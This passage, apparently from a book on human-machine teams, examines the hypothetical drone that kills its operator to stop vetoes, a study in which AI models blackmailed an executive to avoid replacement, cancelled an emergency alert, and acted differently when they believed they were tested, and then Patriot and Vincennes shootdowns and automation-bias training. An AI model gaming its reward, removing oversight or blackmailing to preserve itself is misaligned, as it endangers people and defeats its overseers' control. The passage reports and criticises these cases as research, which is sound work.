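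The penalty for killing the operator can also be too small. If each site is worth r points, the operator vetoes v sites and the penalty is c points, the drone scores more by killing the operator whenever r × v is greater than c. At 10 points per site, a penalty of 50 is enough for three vetoes (30 points) but not for six (60 points). The penalty therefore fails when the operator disagrees with the drone most often, which is when the veto matters most. A penalty of 1,000 would solve that problem, but the designers would still have to anticipate an attack on the tower and every other way an order might fail to arrive.

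The third rule works better because it makes approval part of the task. A drone that removes its operator at the start earns nothing, and doing so after it has its seven approvals doesn't raise its score. But the drone would score 100 if the operator approved all ten sites, so training would favour whatever gets approval, including a display that makes a doubtful target look certain. This version of the story is closer to the ordinary failures of human-machine teams, because the operator is alive and still has a veto, but approves a strike they would have vetoed with better information.

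Designers can also forbid an action outright, regardless of how many points it would score. The War Zone asked why the imaginary trainers had deducted points for attacks on friendly forces instead of blocking them, for example by fencing off areas where the drone could not fire. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, made a similar point in the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*. He said that engineers always add a second, conventionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. This protects the operator only if someone has programmed the second computer to recognize what counts as strange. Without a list of friendly towers, for example, it may not be able to distinguish a strike on one from any other strike.

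### What the conclusion depends on

The table shows which choice scores best. A real drone would make that choice only if several other things were also true.

- **Silence counts as permission.** In the society's account, the human gives the final go or no-go. If the drone needs a go before it can fire, a dead operator can't give one, and the drone has nothing to gain. The War Zone noticed this and asked whether the imaginary system could rewrite its own rules. Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) recalls that Deborah Lee James, a former air force secretary, doubted the service would let a drone switch targets by itself if people would die as a result.

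- **The operator is something the drone can hit.** In a simulator, the operator may be no more than a yes or no that arrives from another part of the program. For the story to work, a programmer has to give the operator a location, make that location vulnerable and arrange for the vetoes to stop when a missile lands there.

- **The system can represent the operator and has learned what its actions do.** Hamilton's talk of points and training suggests reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that lead to higher scores. Such a program would have to hit the operator by accident during training, often enough for the extra points to register. Otherwise it would need a model of the world good enough to work out the consequences without trying them.

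- **It plans ahead.** Destroying the tower earns no points. The gain comes later, from sites that the operator would have protected, so a program that gives little weight to future points would leave the tower alone.

- **It is likely to succeed.** If a failed attempt ends the mission with a score of zero, an attempt with probability q of success is worth 100q on average. That beats 70 only if q is above 0.7.

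A team that built a simulator to meet all these conditions would have come close to deliberately building the failure into it. The BBC reported that people on social media similarly thought such an experiment, if it had happened, was more likely to have followed a planned scenario than to have involved a machine that learned as it went along.

DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) quotes several specialists on the story. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, didn't think it could have happened as Hamilton described it. Paul Scharre, who had helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, was also sceptical, but said that learning systems often do surprising things, usually because they follow directions literally or find a flaw in the scoring, and rarely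 because they have understood their situation and turned on their controller. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell so that it never lost.

The Tetris program and the imaginary drone both protect their scores by preventing an event that would lower them. But the program only had to press a pause button once, and that button was already among its controls. For the drone to do something similar, the whole chain of conditions above would have to hold. Scharre's example is therefore good evidence that a badly scored system will find a solution its designers didn't intend, but weak evidence that an armed drone will attack its own side. Hamilton's word "plausible" covers both claims, though he had good reason to be confident only in the first.

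He was also wrong to suggest that an experiment would add nothing. People can identify a bad scoring rule by reasoning alone, but they need experiments to learn how often a system would discover the flaw and whether a given safeguard would hold. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that her first reaction was "this is why we test". Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND warned Stratton and Kehrt, reporters for the War Horse, that an AI working outside the conditions of its training might do harmful things that nobody intended, and that testing it in every relevant environment is very difficult.

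Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, argued that the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department because it showed officials thinking about safety early. It does show that one officer was worried about the right kind of problem. But Shanahan's assurance that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this" is an expert's opinion, and the episode did not test whether that review or the department's other safeguards would work.

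### What researchers later tested

The hardest of these conditions for a drone trained by trial and error to meet is working out that a particular person is keeping it from its goal. Language models can do this more easily because they can read about the person. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch and colleagues put 16 models to work in fictional companies. The models came from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

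Each model had a harmless business goal and access to the company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive intended to replace it, and found compromising information about him. When the executive's plans also conflicted with the model's goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

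In another scenario, closer to Hamilton's story, an accident had trapped the executive in a room where he would die without help, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Explicit instructions not to cause harm made harmful behaviour less common in the experiments but didn't eliminate it. A designer who relied only on instructions in a prompt would be making a similar mistake to one who relied only on a penalty in training, though the two methods are different.

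The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It went on to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. One reading is that tests make models look safer than they are. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one, however, because the model's own statements sorted the runs into groups, and what a model writes about its situation may not reflect whatever actually drives its behaviour. (The same difficulty arises when language models play war scenarios.)

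The main objection to the study is that its settings were contrived. A real company's inbox would rarely contain a threat, a secret and a deadline within a few messages of one another. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on AI scheming more broadly. They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into animals and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

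Lynch and colleagues had conceded in their own paper much of the criticism that their tests were contrived. They acknowledged that putting the important facts so close together might have drawn the models towards the harmful option, and that they had deliberately left few other ways to reach the goal. They knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. They defended the tests by arguing that developers should look for these failures before giving models more autonomy and more sensitive information.

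This is a good defence of the claim that the behaviour can occur, but it doesn't make 96% an estimate of how often it occurs in offices. The figures are also a poor guide to newer models, since all those tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. None of the models controlled a weapon or earned points for destroying things. Still, the study makes one assumption in the drone story easier to accept, because some systems can evidently identify a person as an obstacle from a written description and act on that. Lynch and colleagues also published their code, so a critic can change the scenario and run it again, which nobody could do with Hamilton's drone.

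### What the public learned

People who followed the story closely could learn from it that a system rewarded for results may have an incentive to get around the person meant to restrain it. Penalizing one way of doing this leaves the others open. The story is easier to remember than most short explanations of this problem.

Many people also learned false things from the story. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, checked an Instagram video that repeated the story from Hamilton's talk. The video, posted on 2 June, the day of the correction, said the drone "had a mind of its own". Hamilton had encouraged this reading by saying that the system "started realising" what the operator was doing. The behaviour he described requires only a badly chosen score and a program able to exploit it, without any rebellion or resentment.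 A viewer who expects a hostile machine will also watch for the wrong danger, since the radiologists and staff officers described earlier had trouble with aids that simply made errors.

The correction didn't reach everyone who had read the original. Task & Purpose kept the headline *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* after updating its article on 2 June, and the denial comes near the end. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the retraction made no difference to people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, because they decided it could have happened anyway. The timing made things worse, because technology leaders had warned that same week that AI might wipe out humanity. Scharre thought that a year earlier the story would have interested only a few specialists.

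Robinson and Bridgewater's report shows how easily a label could have prevented this confusion. Right after covering Hamilton's talk, they describe *Stories from the Future*, a series in which Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, an American officer on exchange with the Royal Air Force, uses invented scenes to raise questions about drones, AI and human-machine teams. They introduce the scenes as fiction, so readers have no reason to mistake them for test results.

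The position of the label matters too. The society put its correction on its own web page, but Full Fact found that a widely shared tweet carried a screenshot of the original description, which people could pass on without the correction. Hamilton could have put the label in the sentence: "Suppose we trained a drone to destroy missile sites, and it lost points whenever the operator said no." A screenshot of that sentence would still have shown that the story was hypothetical. This version would probably have attracted far fewer readers, but they would have had the whole argument, and the obvious thing to dispute would have been the scoring rule.

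## Patriot and Vincennes: training scenarios before real failures

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's highly automated Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three coalition airmen. The crews had done what the army trained them to do, so investigators had to ask what that training had prepared them for. The US Navy had faced a similar question after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

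### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer sorts them into classes such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The computer sorts them by flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answer IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

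In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system and traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely, yet its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

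When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to carry out each step themselves. Hawley says the army came home "very full of itself" and began to trust automatic mode more than it should have.

### The Tornado

The crew that shot down the Tornado were watching for ballistic missiles at 2.48 a.m. local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the RAF inquiry's findings. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not reply to the IFF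 query. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Patriot crew's evidence was weaker than it looked. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and the RAF board thought they should have been much narrower, to fit what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted kind that all coalition aircraft also used.

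The computer had also used the missing reply to classify the track, so a crew who took the silence as confirmation of that classification would have counted the same fact twice.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider view of the airspace and could reach their battalion only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a wider view, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

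The crew could also have waited, and the board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew were fully trained, and mostly to recognise generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so an instructor could not simply have told them to hold fire. They needed practice in telling which alarms left them time to wait a few seconds.

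### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before the system engaged any target. Some units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Ten days later, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track on the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, a PAC-3, uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight. Since there was no ballistic missile, the seeker found an F/A-18 instead. The pilot was Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

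Because of the precaution adopted after the first accident, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. Hawley thinks the tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the evidence against the track looked much clearer afterwards.

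By the ministry's account, the crew that shot down the Tornado decided to launch, whereas the launcher that destroyed the F/A-18 fired before anyone had decided to launch. Hawley argues that this difference matters little if the crew is badly prepared, because a crew that approves whatever the system proposes makes it fully automatic in practice, whichever mode they have chosen.

### What the crews had practised

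The army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" instead of "the exercise of high-level judgment", and called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain that the army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, as a list of tasks with a standard for each. A trainee could meet every standard and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole. Because the army's evaluations covered only the routine, crews and commanders mistook mastery of the routine for readiness.

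In their units, crews also did much of their scenario practice without an expert to explain why a decision was good or bad. They seldom practiced the judgments they needed in 2003, such as whether a label fitted the wider situation and what would happen if they waited.

Patriot crews also had little time to learn. Hawley and his two co-authors estimate that a new US officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months, half of it on the job. An enlisted assistant needed about nine months, and spent more than half of the initial course on maintenance. An Israeli officer doing the equivalent job needed at least 31 months, including service in a unit, and a US air traffic controller needed 28 to 40. The researchers don't claim that either longer programme is the right length, and they give no figures on whether Israeli crews make fewer mistakes.

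The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. Its task force found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

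The army's training had worked well against missiles. The task force counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. With the two shootdowns, that makes eleven engagements, so 18% were against friendly aircraft, a large enough share that decisions to fire needed careful checking. But there was only about one such shootdown per 20,500 sorties, so a crew could go through an entire war without meeting a case that would have taught them to check.

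### How a drill teaches an expectation

Trainees who repeat a scenario learn how to respond to an alarm and what an alarm usually means. That expectation may be badly wrong in war, even if the response is just as useful there.

As with ARGUS's alerts, the answer depends on the base rate, which can be very different in a drill and in a war. Suppose that a certain combination of speed and descent is twenty times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. In a drill where half of all tracks are missiles, a track with that combination is a missile 95% of the time (20 ÷ 21). Where only one track in a hundred is a missile, the figure is 17% (20 ÷ 119). Each successful drill strengthens the habit of firing at once, which is sensible there but can be wrong in a war, even if the crew reads the screen equally well.

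Repetition adds a second problem. Hawley and his co-authors say that a training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and begin to "game" it. They know what the track is before they have examined it. An instructor who counts correct engagements would mistake this for improvement.

Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, make expectation a subject of training in its own right. They argue that lessons in telling friend from enemy must counter the harmful effects of expectancy as well as build skill. Their paper is a research agenda, so it supports the idea as a proposal and doesn't show that such lessons work. (The controlled evidence on practising with failures comes from simulators.)

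Given this arithmetic, instructors could add long stretches to the drills in which every alarm is false or no alarm sounds. These would be dull and use up simulator time, and they might teach crews to doubt real missiles. The drills would therefore also need real attacks, mixed in unpredictably.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus that had just left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, covers the case alongside the Patriot shootdowns and the airliners shot down by missiles in 2014 and 2020. Unlike Patriot in 2003, the ship's computer system, Aegis, had tracked the aircraft correctly.

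The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft. American intelligence had reported Iranian F-14 fighters there, and the crew decided that the approaching aircraft was an F-14. It did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

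Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the navy's investigation, which could compare the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered and had told one another. The contrast was stark:

| | Data recorded by Aegis | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | The aircraft climbed steadily from take-off | It was descending towards the ship |
| Identification | It answered with a Mode III code, the kind that civil aircraft use | It had answered in Mode II, a military mode |

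The Mode II report may have started with a real signal. The investigators thought an operator had probably left his IFF equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had moved on, picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and attached its reply to the wrong track. The false descent is harder to explain this way, because the ship's own data contained the correct altitudes.

The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that crew members, once convinced that they faced an F-14, unconsciously distorted the incoming data to fit the attack they expected. They reported a descent because an attacking fighter would descend towards the ship. Their reports then reached the captain as seemingly new evidence of an attack, although the crew's expectation had helped to produce them.

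The Vincennes error was almost the reverse of automation bias. Members of the ship's crew reported things that the machine's correct data contradicted, whereas the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado accepted a wrong label from the machine. A rule such as "always question the computer" might have helped the Patriot crew, but the Vincennes crew would have done better to reread the computer's numbers. Both crews needed somebody to ask what evidence would show that the track was not an attacker.

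The display probably made this harder. Aegis did not show altitude on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers used, so an operator had to read changing figures on a small screen and work out the trend. The figures would be easy to misread in the middle of a gunfight. The investigators recommended changing the display, which suggests they did not think expectation was the whole explanation.

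The evidence that training led the crew to expect an attack is weaker for the Vincennes than for Patriot. The navy had built Aegis to defend a fleet against mass attacks by aircraft and missiles, and crews preparing for such a battle will practise against many attackers. But the Vincennes crew had more immediate reasons to expect an attack. Iranian boats were already firing on them, they had heard about the F-14s, and they had a false report of a military signal. Fogarty's team also named stress and fixation on the task as likely influences. "Scenario fulfillment" describes how people handled the data after they had formed an expectation, whether or not it came from a simulator.

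The commander of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby, concluded that the same aircraft was not a threat. He had trained in the same navy as the captain of the Vincennes but was not in the same gunfight, so the comparison can't separate the effects of temperament, stress and preparation.

### Rival explanations

Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the Tornado findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF board, by contrast, listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, most of which concerned Patriot, its crew or the control of the airspace.

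The transponder is a strong candidate for the cause of the Tornado shootdown, since the RAF board found that a correct encrypted reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. The Defense Science Board's task force said that this type of IFF had performed "very poorly" in the war and that many training exercises had already shown the weakness. It was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it properly. The organisation had failed to learn from these exercises, and no amount of practice by the crew would have corrected that.

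Faulty classification is also a well-supported explanation for the two Patriot cases. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad in the first, and interference produced a false missile track in the second. Faulty classification can't explain the Vincennes case, where the recorded track was correct.

The rules of engagement explain why crews could fire lawfully, but they don't explain as well why the crews believed they were under attack. The RAF board faulted Patriot's rules for not being robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft. The captain of the Vincennes also had to consider the risk of waiting. Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark the year before, and the navy had blamed the ship's officers for failing to defend it.

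The evidence that fatigue contributed is weaker. Greitzer and Andrews list sleep loss and continuous operations among the main contributors to past friendly-fire losses, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was working in the middle of the night. But the RAF board did not list fatigue among its eight factors, and both the false label and the missing IFF reply could have occurred with a rested crew.

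Poor training is the most likely reason the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not question the system's label. The RAF board, the army's board and the Defense Science Board task force all criticised the training for teaching crews to act on the system's output while giving them too little practice in doubting it. These groups shared evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three separate investigations.

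The rarity of the shootdowns is also a good reason not to treat poor training as the main cause. As many as 40 US Patriot units took part in the war, presumably with much the same preparation, and their radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two of those encounters ended in a shootdown. Poor training must therefore have combined with something rarer, such as a dead transponder or a false track. Investigators could not test whether a better-trained crew would have held fire after seeing the same screen, and the task force admitted that it often had too little data to establish exact causes.

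Hawley believes the army had fair warning. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on research into automation and air defence. Twelve years later, a senior warrant officer from the investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The remark is stronger as a criticism of the army than as proof that the failures were predictable, because Hawley himself says his field can predict what kinds of mistakes people will make with automation but is very weak at predicting how many they will make, or when.

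### What changed in training

In 2004, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory investigated the Patriot shootdowns. Its two main recommendations were that the army give operators effective control over engagements and reconsider how much expertise they needed. Hawley describes the next five years in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

The first recommendation led to an equipment change called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. It achieves what commanders had wanted from keeping the launchers on standby, without the same drawback. But the team found that each design change also gave crews new things to learn. Weapon Safe offers little protection if crews have learned to consent every time.

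For the second recommendation, the team and the army's Air Defense School ran a trial with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. The trial used separate training equipment, new lessons and instructors who were expert operators. It centered on deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on difficult cases while an expert corrects them. Hawley reports that the training worked well and was well received. He gives no scores or comparison group, and the people who judged the trial had helped to design it, so the results are encouraging but not strong evidence.

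The army then let units acquire the equipment but did little to adopt the method, which Hawley considered much more important. Without an expert to correct them, a crew with a new simulator could just rehearse the old drills more often.

*Patriot Wars* reports that by 2017 instructors were teaching crews how to query the system about a doubtful track, and that scenarios included incidents like those of 2003. This was a clear improvement on unquestioning trust. But the army had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

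Training on old accidents also has a limit, because a crew may learn to spot a descending Tornado with no IFF and still be unprepared for a different false alarm. The Defense Science Board had recommended confusing training scenarios that included "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and his co-authors supported this but warned that such surprises soon become routine. They wanted instructors to present the 2003 errors as examples of a larger class, vary them, and discuss after each run why a decision had been right or wrong.

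The navy reached similar conclusions after the Vincennes. Hawley and his co-authors report that more than ten years of research led the navy to recommend training Aegis crews in adaptive decision-making, for situations that the drills don't cover, and training whole teams as well as individuals. Team training is especially relevant to the Vincennes because crew members took a colleague's mistaken report as evidence. A team that trains together can practise asking where a report came from.

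The best available evidence on whether the Patriot changes worked is discouraging. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's chief of operational testing, concluded from a later user test that Patriot required more expertise than the army's training standard provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

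The lack of further shootdowns in the 2003 war doesn't settle the matter either. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more in that war. Even without this restriction, a clean record would be weak evidence. At the 2003 rate of two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, a second war of the same size would have about a 14% chance (e⁻²) of passing without one, assuming that the accidents were independent.

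## Simulator training in which the automation fails on purpose

People who have seen an automated aid make a mistake are less likely to go along with its next mistake, at least in the same simulator and within a few hours. A few laboratory experiments support this, so the army had some reason to put incidents like those of 2003 into its Patriot scenarios. But practice with one kind of mistake seems to give little protection against another.

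The laboratory method comes from *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). When the aid failed, the volunteers who had it responded far less often than those who had only the flight instruments. Both groups could read the instruments, so the aid had made people worse at using them.

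### A spacecraft with a fallible repair aid

Skitka and her colleagues measured automation bias but didn't try to reduce it through training. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology later tried to, using a simulation called AutoCAMS in which one person supervises a spacecraft's life-support system. The version in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) has subsystems for oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an aid called AFIRA identifies the fault and the operator decides which repair to order. A repair takes 60 seconds, and the wrong one doesn't fix the fault. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking the aid competes with other work.

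The simulator hides each tank level, flow rate and graph until the operator clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds and records the click. The researchers worked out which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, usually two to four, and counted how many of them the operator opened before ordering the repair. An operator who opened three of four necessary readings would score 75%. The measure turned out to have an important limitation, because a click proves only that the reading was on the screen.

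In the usual design, participants first spend about four hours learning to find faults without the aid. The researchers then introduce the aid and tell everyone that it can be wrong. During practice, the aid makes errors for one group but not for a comparison group. Later, it gives both groups a wrong diagnosis.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this design with 24 participants. Those who had met false diagnoses in training checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards than those who had only heard that it might fail, which is good evidence that planted failures change how people check. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants, or five people, followed a false diagnosis in the test. That is too few to show that the training prevented any errors, so the experiment is only weak evidence that planted failures change what people decide. If the two groups were the same size,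 chance alone would split the five errors four to one or wider about a third of the time.

### Missing a fault and naming the wrong one

When an aid misses a fault, the operator has to check for problems without an alarm as a prompt, which can lead to an omission error. If the aid instead identifies the wrong fault, the operator is already responding to an alarm and has to question the diagnosis to avoid a commission error.

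Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested whether practice with a diagnostic aid that misses faults protects people against both its misses and its false diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. During an hour of practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and none for the other. The students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute unit, so nobody could overlook a miss. In the 100-minute test, which contained 14 faults, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

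The group that had practised with misses looked at the instruments more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. At the first missed fault, 18% of them failed to act in time, compared with 80% of the students who had only heard a warning. This is a large difference, even with only ten or eleven people in each group. By the second missed fault it had almost disappeared (18% and 22%), presumably because the comparison group had now experienced a miss too. That group learned about as much from one real failure as the other had from practice, but an air-defence crew can't safely learn that way.

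Practice with misses did not change how many students followed the false diagnosis. About three-quarters did, in almost equal numbers from each group. Those who caught it had opened 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. Bahner and colleagues note that practice with false diagnoses also had a specific effect in earlier work, where trainees checked more than the comparison group only after an alarm, and not while the aid was silent.

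Another team tested this with a longer delay. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours in a similar simulation, with an aid that was always right, one that sometimes missed faults or one that sometimes named the wrong fault. A week later, all of them worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did, so an instructor with time for only one kind of failure should probably use wrong diagnoses.

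This narrowness is partly sensible. A person who learns that an aid's alarm is unreliable has little reason to doubt its diagnoses, and Bahner and colleagues consider the ability to separate the two necessary for trusting a system to the right degree. But the failures a trainee experiences may not represent the aid's real weaknesses. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training cover every function of an aid and every way it can fail. For a Patriot crew, that would mean practising with false tracks, mislabelled aircraft and real missiles that the system doesn't report.

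### One wrong diagnosis at the start

In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. Three groups used different versions of the aid, and one worked without it. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it despite the warning. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 correctly identified the same fault.

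The version of the aid made no significant difference to this error, whether it only named the fault, also listed what to do, or carried out the repair once the student agreed. When the researchers took the aid away for the last block, students who had used the most automated version controlled the oxygen slightly worse than at the start, while the other groups had improved. This is weak evidence of lost skill, but the decline appeared after only two hours with the aid.

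The second experiment tested the effect of experience, using 88 engineering students and the most automated aid. The students first had to pass a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand, according to an earlier account of the same experiment, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). All of them then heard the same warning. For half, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then got either 5 or 20 diagnoses right before the wrong one used as the test.

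| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students who followed the final wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, 9 of the 44 students who had not met an earlier failure (20%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had (5%). The difference is 16 percentage points, but with so few errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 29. If the earlier failure had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, by an exact calculation. The result is promising but needs repeating with more people.

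Two effects the researchers expected did not appear. A longer run of correct diagnoses didn't make students significantly more likely to follow the wrong one, and students without an earlier failure didn't check less as the session went on. Students without an earlier failure opened 92% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 97% among those who had met one.

After the early failure, students' trust in the aid, rated on a ten-point scale, dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking nearly everything even after it had recovered. An instructor who only asks trainees how much they trust a system could therefore miss the more important change in how much they check it.

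These findings seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review which concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias in novices or experts. The two are consistent if "prevent" means "eliminate". A planted failure made the error rarer, but two students still followed the second wrong diagnosis after being fooled by, or at least shown, the first.

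### Looking without seeing

Skitka and her colleagues had proposed that people follow wrong advice because they either don't look for other evidence or discount what they find. The Berlin experiments suggest a third reason, that people look at the evidence without taking it in. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, while students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis.

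In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the aid, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. The standard level is what they would have seen if the aid had been right. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

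Those three students resemble the Vincennes crew members who reported the descent they expected. The numbers are tiny, and questions asked afterwards measure memory as well as attention. But 73 of the 77 students who caught the error could recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

A checklist that requires trainees to open four readings may lead them to click through all four without thinking. It would be better for an instructor to judge trainees by asking them to state a value and say what it should be if the aid is right. The Berlin researchers used such questions only to measure attention, so somebody would need to test this suggestion.

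### How many failures, when, and with what warning

The evidence supports training with at least one failure of each important kind. The second Berlin experiment used one failure, a wrong diagnosis, and the study of missed faults used two. Neither compared different numbers of failures, so they can't show whether more would help.

The rate of failures matters as well as their number. Trainees who see an aid miss two faults out of ten may expect that rate in service, much as Patriot crews whose drills are full of missiles could come to expect missiles. Instructors can tell trainees the real failure rate afterwards, or spread the failures over many uneventful sessions.

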